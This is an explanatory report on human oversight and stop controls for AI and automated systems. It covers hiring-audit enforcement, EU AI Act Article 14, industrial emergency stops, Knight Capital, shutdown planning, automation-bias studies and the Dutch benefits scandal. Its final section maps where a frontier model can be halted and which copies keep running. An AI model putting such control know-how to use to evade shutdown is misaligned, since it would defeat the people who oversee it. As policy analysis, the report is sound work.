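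In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also found problems with the law's metrics and data requirements. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that built software to help employers comply, so they had little commercial reason to criticize the law.

All of this matters more because the city did not check the audits closely. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according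 to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

The Comptroller's work is also the best evidence *for* audits. Its staff reviewed the same companies as the city and found many more possible violations, and the city promised to change. The staff did not rely on the department's own account of its performance, whereas auditors of hiring systems rely on employers and vendors for most of what they see.

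The law may have changed some behaviour even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools. Whether applicants benefited is unknown, because nobody has to audit the recruiters who replaced the tools.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, though it covers the department's work in general, not hiring audits in particular. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The city's oversight of its own AI use has a similar weakness because it relies on agencies to report which tools they use, as City & State (2026) noted in coverage of another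 state audit.

The EU has avoided some of these mistakes. Its list of high-risk uses makes it harder for employers to argue that a CV-ranking tool is exempt, and the logs it requires should give regulators something to check. But the provider still writes the monitoring plan, chooses most of what the logs contain and tells the deployer what to watch. The Commission could limit that discretion in its 2027 template by requiring providers to measure errors at the cut-off deployers use, to report results for each affected group with the number of people they are based on, and to state in advance what result would trigger a review.

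## The stop control on a single system

When monitoring finds a fault, someone has to be able to stop the system before it does more harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk uses, as one part of human oversight. The duty starts in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

### What Article 14 requires

A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively the whole time it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

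- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene while it runs, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

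The provider must make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". A tool that scores a few hundred applications a day may need only a setting that turns off the scores, whereas AI that steers machinery needs a control that someone can reach within seconds.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a CV-ranking tool might build in a switch that hides the ranking and tell employers to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected CVs. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers have some incentive to leave as much oversight as they can to deployers, since writing instructions costs less than engineering.

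Remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, has an extra safeguard. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A stop button, by contrast, lets the system carry on until somebody intervenes. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may accept it without checking. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the check is considered disproportionate under that law. This is a large exception because a false match in those settings can lead to arrest or detention.

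### Missing details and late standards

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) argues that Article 14 requires providers to build a means of stopping but leaves open who may order a stop, on what evidence, and when the system may restart. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

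The criticism is fair, although the deployer's duty to suspend a risky system partly answers the first question. The EU left further detail to the technical standards, which are delayed.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2025). By May 2026 they had split it into parts, and the draft of the first part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Human oversight is now the third part. Germany's standards body, DIN, published a draft of it in August, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the public consultation.

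The draft's table of contents, published by DIN, divides oversight into reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It also lists clauses on how quickly people must react, what to do when no human could intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. The clause on moving to a safe state is about a page long at most, so each provider will probably still have to work out what a safe state means for its own product. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

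### Two ways to stop a machine

Factory engineers have long dealt with machines that are dangerous to stop, and their rules come mainly from two international standards. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop, which a person must be able to start with a single action and which overrides the machine's other functions. IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine, called stop categories. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* warns that people often confuse the two.

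Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a robot maker's manual, describes the three categories:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, which both end with the power off, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. The choice depends on what the machine does when it loses power. A category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, is right for a conveyor belt that halts by itself. A crane that holds steel with an electromagnet would drop its load, so it needs a category 1 stop, which lowers the load before the power goes off. According to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, designers should choose the category based on a risk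 assessment and what the machine has to do.

Shutting down a chemical plant takes even more care. The running process may be keeping heat and pressure under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or toxic release that the operators wanted to prevent. Perez notes that U.S. law therefore requires an emergency shutdown procedure that assigns the shutdown to qualified operators.

A stopped machine may not stay safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Hand brakes and air brakes held it, and a running locomotive kept up the air pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, but nobody made sure that the train would stay in place without it. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and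 47 people died.

A safe state is therefore a condition of everything the system affects, and someone has to define it before choosing the stop. The Act does not define the term. These examples show what it could mean in practice:

| System | Danger of simply switching it off | Safe state | Suitable stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that flags welfare claims | Claims wait for a score that never comes | Caseworkers receive every claim, and recent flags are on hold | Stop scoring at once and redirect the queue |
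| Share-trading software | Orders already sent stay in the market | No live orders, no new ones, and a trader in charge of the shares it bought | Block new orders, then cancel old ones |
| Robot arm holding a load | The arm drops the load | The load is on the ground and the arm has no power | Lower the load, then cut power |
| AI that controls a water plant | Pumps and chemical dosing freeze at their last setting | Operators run the plant by hand | Hand over one process at a time, then disconnect |

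Control Design explains that engineers treat the emergency stop as a complementary measure because it does not keep people away from the danger. A machine's blade still needs guards around it. By the same reasoning, a stop button on a hiring tool does not replace testing the tool for bias before launch.

### Knight Capital and the trading rule

In share trading, software can act faster than people can work out what is wrong. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in listed U.S. shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS was ordinary automated software, not machine learning, but stopping it posed much the same problem as stopping an AI system.

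The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the U.S. securities regulator, describes how the failure happened. Before a new trading programme began on 1 August, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused an old setting, which on the eighth server switched on a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That feature had once stopped sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and did not retest the rest, so the feature no longer stopped when it should have.

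In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran, though the actual loss depended on what the positions were worth when Knight got rid of them.

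Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the router, so the orders continued. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

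Technicians instead looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old feature on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, since one of its trading groups had them for some strategies.

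If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have kept it to about $51 million. The technicians could have done that without understanding the fault, but they needed permission to stop first and investigate later, and a set limit at which to stop.

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The rule sets out what the control must achieve and leaves the design to the firm. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), said the rule does not require a single button for everything.

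The regulation's first chapter, *General organisational requirements*, also requires that a firm's compliance staff at all times either have access to the kill functionality or be in contact with someone who does. This puts the stop within reach of people whose jobs do not depend on the trading desk's profits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to set policies on their members' kill functionality and on suspending a member's access.

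This control would have solved only part of Knight's problem. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades, and a router with the same fault would keep sending new orders until someone disconnected it. Trading software is also easier to stop than most AI in sensitive uses. A firm can count its orders by the second, whereas a benefits office may need weeks to find out that a flag was wrong. Knight lost its own money, and that risk gives any trading firm a strong reason to install a good switch. When a welfare tool fails, most of the harm falls on claimants, so the office that runs it has less reason to spend money on a switch unless the law requires it.

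### A shutdown plan, step by step

A shutdown plan sets out in advance what Knight's technicians had to improvise. For a benefits office whose AI tool flags suspicious claims, the plan would need at least six parts.

The plan lists the events that justify a stop, such as an error rate above the monitoring limit, a security breach, or discrimination that the office cannot fix quickly. For each event, it compares the harm of stopping with the harm of carrying on. It also sets how much of the system to stop. For example, if a fault affects only claims from self-employed people, the office might turn off scoring for that group alone.

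Somebody must have the power to order the stop, and a deputy must have it when that person is away. Under California's rule for oil refineries, adopted after a 2012 fire at a Chevron plant, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one, according to Perez. In a benefits office, any caseworker could recommend a stop, and the head of the service could order it the same day.

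Perez has some evidence that missing authority is a common problem. Two language models classified about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and the analysis kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. When harms such as fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scores could have been stopped but were not, someone usually had the practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to do so. For vehicles and robots, the means to intervene was usually missing. The 80% figure is probably too high for AI faults in general, because a fault that somebody stops early may never reach such a database. The difference between the two kinds of system is more informative. It suggests that an office with a scoring tool should worry more about who has the authority to stop it than about the stop control itself.

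The plan lists the technical steps in order. The office turns off new scores, puts recent flags on hold before investigators act on them, and saves the logs and the current version of the software as evidence. The office also has to know which other programs use the scores. If the payment system treats a missing score as a high risk, turning off the tool could freeze everyone's benefits. Once the tool is off, it should stay off until an authorised person deliberately turns it back on. Industrial robots follow the same principle, so releasing the stop button does not by itself restart the machine.

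**Fallback.** Someone has to do the work while the system is off, and this is often the hardest part to arrange. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive each week and a caseworker needs 20 minutes to screen one. Screening them all by hand would take about 3,300 hours a week, or about 90 full-time staff. If the office cut those jobs when it bought the tool, it can still switch the tool off but would struggle to do the work without it. It could instead check a random 5% of claims, which would take four or five people, and pay the rest without screening. More fraud would get through for a few weeks, but far fewer honest claimants would face a needless investigation. The office should also test the fallback for bias, as Amsterdam's experience suggests.

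Caseworkers need to know at once that the scores have stopped, and investigators need to know which flags to ignore. Claimants whose payments have stalled should hear why and what will happen next. The provider and the national authority must also be told about any suspension that the AI Act requires.

A case from the London Underground shows why people need to hear that something is being done. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke from a faulty motor filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so and the doors stayed shut. About 13 people, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. People who get no answer from a benefits office are in less danger, but they too may make their position worse, for example by borrowing at high interest.

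The plan should make the restart depend on evidence that the fault is gone, not on a date. U.S. regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in March 2019 after two crashes and set no date for its return. They lifted the ban in November 2020 and required specified corrections to each aircraft before it flew again. The benefits office could require a repaired tool to pass its original tests and then run for a month without sending its flags to investigators, while staff compare the flags with their own decisions. Someone other than the person who repaired the tool should approve the restart, because managers under pressure to clear a backlog will otherwise be tempted to accept the first fix that seems to work.

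The office should rehearse the whole shutdown plan at least once a year. Staff who have not screened a claim by hand for three years will be slow at it, and the office may discover during a rehearsal that the only person with the password has left. Even a good plan does not ensure that overseers will use a stop control when they should.

### How Montana dropped its shutdown duty

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it, would have required several of these steps wherever an AI system controlled all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The deployer would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have had to consider what disruption a shutdown might cause, and each year to review and test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

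This rule was better than Article 14 in one respect, because it required a working fallback as well as a way to stop the system. The "reasonable" time limit was vague, but a fixed number of minutes could hardly have suited every site, since operators may be able to take over a pumping station much faster than a refinery.

The Senate committee removed the duty by replacing "shutdown capabilities" with "a risk management policy". The Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment shows that Zolnikov requested the change himself. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, less than three months after its introduction, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening of the rules.

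| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system that controls critical infrastructure | Only a "critical" AI system, one that makes or substantially influences a consequential decision |
| Ability to return to human control | Required | Not required |
| Fallback without the AI | Required, with yearly review and testing | Not required |
| Written policy | Must include the fallback | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised risk framework |
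| Timing of the policy | No separate deadline | After deployment, with no deadline |

The final version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires an operator only to consider a recognised framework, and lets it start writing the required policy when the AI is already running the plant. The frameworks may still lead a careful operator to build a stop control. Supporters can also say that the act spares operators a second set of rules, since a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies it.

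The narrower coverage may matter even more. The act does not define "consequential decision". In Colorado, the term covers only decisions about individuals. If it means the same in this act, software that sets the pressure in a water main does not make consequential decisions, and the act may not cover many of the systems that control infrastructure most directly.

The rest of the act makes it harder for state and local governments to restrict the private use of computing. A restriction that infringes on property rights or free expression must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a "compelling government interest". The bill as introduced included returning AI-run infrastructure to human control among those interests. The enacted text lists having a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so a county or state agency could still defend a shutdown rule for its waterworks,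 but it would have to convince a court that returning the system to human control is a compelling interest.

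## Whether human overseers step in when they should

A person with a stop button still has to notice that something is wrong and decide to press it. Knight Capital's technicians knew they had a problem. A caseworker who reviews flagged benefit claims may not notice one, because wrong flags look much like correct ones and the caseworker sees only one file at a time.

### What makes people accept a wrong answer

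Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person acts on a tool's wrong advice, for example by investigating an honest claimant because the tool flagged the claim. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the tool gave no warning. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, where pilots relied on automated cockpit alerts instead of checking for problems themselves.

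People can also err the other way, by ignoring a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the right answer, while studies of aversion mostly involve forecasts of what people will do. Simply telling staff to distrust the tool could make them reject good advice as well as bad.

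Some of the clearest evidence on what worsens automation bias comes from a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Many offices create this problem by accident when they let staff accept a score with one click but make them fill in a form to override it.

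People defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Some studies find that time pressure increases this deference, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence as mixed and possibly dependent on the task.

Authority and blame are harder to test in a laboratory. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. That should help only if they answer both for wrongly overriding the machine and for wrongly accepting its output. If managers question every override but never an acceptance, a caseworker's safest choice is to agree with the machine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) warns that overseers can also end up responsible for outcomes they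 had no real power to change.

### Experiments with planted errors

To measure automation bias, researchers often put errors into an AI's advice and see whether people notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning. The other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they averaged 73.3%.

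Other experiments found both smaller and much larger effects. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared the conclusions of people in radiography before and after they saw the AI's opinion. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of a simulated AI. The effects differ partly because the experiments used different comparisons.

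| Who received wrong advice | Change in accuracy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians trained in AI, with errors in half their cases | −14.0 points, after adjustment | Physicians who received error-free AI advice |
| All participants in the radiography study | −4.8 points | Their own answers before any AI feedback |
| Students in the radiography study | −9.6 points | Their own answers before any AI feedback |
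| Very experienced radiologists | −36.8 points | Their accuracy when the suggestion was right |
| Inexperienced radiologists | −59.9 points | Their accuracy when the suggestion was right |

The radiologists' figures would probably be lower in ordinary practice. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. At the low end of the range, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the U.S. Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias in fewer than a tenth of cases in each group.

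Correct AI advice also raised accuracy in the radiography study, by 13.4 points. If those averages held at any AI error rate, participants would do better on average with the AI than without it as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, the figure is about 42%. So an organisation can truthfully report that its staff perform better with AI even though they accept many of its mistakes. The average matters to a manager, but a person the AI has wrongly flagged needs the reviewer to catch that error.

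Reviewers may catch only a minority of an AI tool's errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Caseworkers do a very different job, but if they caught the same share of the 400 valid claims that the tool wrongly flags each week in the earlier monitoring example, about 270 to 300 would still go to investigators.

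Overseers also find it hard to judge how well they are doing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI agents. They kept running tests and inspecting the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. An employer who asks overseers whether they feel in control, or counts how many checks they run, could easily be falsely reassured.

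### Recruiters and lenders who knew the AI could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Each professional chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

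About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that professionals followed the two AI systems equally, and that the warning made no visible difference. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time.

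The researchers therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the biased advice still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

These professionals often rejected the machine's advice, but they did not single out the unfair advice. This suggests that frequent overrides are not proof of independent judgment. In interviews, 13 participants said that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent the rest, but their answer would explain why a general warning about discrimination had so little effect.

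The experiment may understate what a good recruiter can do. The researchers deliberately gave the AI only information the professionals could also see, so nobody could correct it with a fact it lacked. A real recruiter can call a former employer or ask about a gap in a CV.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over the years, and many had to repay sums they could not afford. Some families broke up under the strain. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

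When the Dutch childcare benefits model flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains that the civil servant received no information about why the score was high. The reviewer could search the file for something suspicious, but could not tell whether the applicant's nationality had raised the score and so had no particular reason to discount it. The model also adjusted itself with experience, and Amnesty describes a loop in which it flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones.

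Better explanations might not have led officials to step in. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* reports that when the authorities suspected fraud by some people with links to a country, they manually searched for all applicants of that nationality. An official who thought this was reasonable could have read "high score because of nationality" and approved the flag anyway.

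A stop button would not have helped these reviewers much either, because each one saw only individual files. To detect and stop the discrimination, someone would have had to compare flags across nationalities and have the authority to act on the result. The Dutch are still debating such tools. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

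### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that a rule requiring human review can itself cause harm. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

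Rules that restrict fully automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, invite rubber-stamping. Rules that let staff override the system give them a power that they usually have already and, on Green's reading of the evidence, tend to use badly. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Rules that require "meaningful" oversight do not define the term. Judging by the documents, overseers should understand the system, be free to disagree with it and weigh all the relevant information. But Green argues that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to verify the advice.

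Green concludes that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. A court has no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence. If the score is allowed to change sentences, judges have to use their discretion to protect defendants from its errors, and the evidence suggests that they often won't.

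Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who adopt a system to the people who oversee it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the department disciplined the officers involved. The chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use such a system deserve more of the blame than the detective who trusted it.

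Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm is acceptable for that decision at all. It would then need experimental evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that they make better decisions with it. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because they are easier to recruit, and then the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's justification, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. After that, the agency would track how staff use the algorithm, including whether overrides differ by race.

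The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI tools, but it does not require a city that buys one to run an experiment to show that its own staff catch errors.

One objection is that a small town can't afford to run a trial for every tool it buys, although a provider with fifty municipal customers could run one for all of them. Green's default also favours people working without the algorithm when evidence is missing, and they may be no fairer, as in Amsterdam. Green accepts that agencies should look for other reforms rather than just keep what they have, but those reforms would need evidence too.

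### Where people and AI did better together

The best evidence against pessimism about human oversight comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that followed about 106,000 women randomly assigned to breast cancer screening with or without AI. The AI sorted images by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

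Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. Doctors found cancers between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not worse by more than an agreed margin, which it did.

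This is strong evidence for using AI in screening, but weaker evidence that radiologists will notice when the AI is wrong, because the figures measure what radiologists and AI achieved together. A very accurate system can raise the overall detection rate even if its users seldom correct it.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, come closer to testing human judgment. They ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in a U.S. county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

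Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The social workers did not simply follow the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score let them concentrate on what had changed instead of searching through a family's history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They had to estimate this because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide.

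A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides more direct evidence on overrides. The county's child welfare hotline used a similar score, and the fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even for the highest scores, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. Most of the errors were small, so the study shows little about how staff would respond to a badly broken tool.

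The child welfare workers knew what the caller had just told them, which the algorithm did not. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no extra information, and the Dutch reviewers did not even know the reasons for a score. Radiologists look at the same image as the AI, but they have years of training in reading it on their own. The county's social workers also discussed each case as a team, and Grimon and Mills found larger gains in equity where the teams were larger. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences matters most.

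Green's view that people generally oversee algorithms badly now looks too broad, so the proposal to test each arrangement before use looks better. A job title or a line in a policy is a poor guide to whether oversight will work.

### Design measures and their measured effects

Attaching a warning to each piece of AI advice is one of the few measures with a clear result from a randomised trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 physicians with AI training. Each assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The physicians who saw them scored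 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The interval is wide, and the trial tested the two cues together, so either might have produced most of the effect. Besides reminding physicians to pay attention, the traffic light gave them a second opinion. If all the models made the same mistake, a green light could make a wrong answer more convincing.

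Training alone has a weaker record. The 44 physicians in the earlier trial had all taken the 20-hour course, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't rule out that the course helped somewhat, but it clearly was not enough. Green considers it more promising to have people record a preliminary decision before they see the machine's, and some experiments have found that this improves their use of its advice. It would suit a benefits office, where a caseworker could assess a claim before opening the score, but it would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

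*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving staff protected authority, meaning they can override the machine without harming their careers, and training them on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. It reports no measured effect for either. The evidence from Allegheny County is only indirect. Staff there were willing to challenge wrong scores even when they needed approval, but the study did not test whether they would have done so more often without that requirement.

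Seeded errors are deliberate mistakes that an employer plants in normal work. Airport security does something similar when software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. The medical experiments show that planted errors can measure how many mistakes people catch, but they do not show that planting them regularly keeps staff alert, which is what an employer would hope for.

The measurement is useful even without that effect. Suppose a benefits office adds 50 invented claims with wrong flags to its caseworkers' queue and they catch 15, or 30%. The true catch rate probably lies between about 17% and 43%, which is imprecise but enough for the office to conclude that its caseworkers miss most of the tool's mistakes. The office would have to remove the invented claims before they reached investigators. It should also tell staff about the tests in advance, or they may treat the first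 one as a trap.

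## How a large AI model can be shut down

A frontier model runs in many places at once, unlike a benefits office's scoring tool, which runs in one place and can be switched off with one setting. The company that offers the model copies its weights onto thousands of servers in several data centres, and software sends each user's request to servers with spare capacity. If the company switches off one data centre, most users won't notice because the software sends their requests to the others.

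Shutting down a model can mean several things. The model might stop answering one customer, or stop answering everyone while its weights stay loaded so that it can resume. The company might clear the weights from every server but keep a copy in storage. It might also delete every copy it has, although it could never prove that nobody else had one. For the first stage of an emergency, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sets the goal of stopping an out-of-control system from operating freely, even if the system still exists. That would be enough for most faults, and a stored copy helps investigators find the cause.

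In August 2026, OpenAI also restricted Astra, a model then in development, because it could not rule out that Astra's hacking skills had reached the company's "Critical" level. According to Perez, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools, but continued developing it.

### Five places to stop a model

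Suppose a wholesaler pays its suppliers using an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it act. The agent begins paying fake invoices. The table shows five ways to intervene, partly based on Perez's list of places to halt an agent.

| Action | Who usually controls it | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the user | The developer, or a cloud company that sells access | The wholesaler's use of the model | The model, for every other customer |
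| Withdraw the tools | The wholesaler, or its bank | New payments through that tool | The model, and any other tools the agent has |
| Stop inference | The developer and its cloud partners | New output for all customers | The agent's own software, with instructions it has already received |
| Remove the model from servers | The developer and every company that hosts a copy | A quick restart on those servers | Copies elsewhere |
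| Cut the power | The data centre or electricity company | Everything in the building | Other data centres |

Blocking users causes the least disruption, but the company has to know whom to block. In June 2026 the U.S. government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

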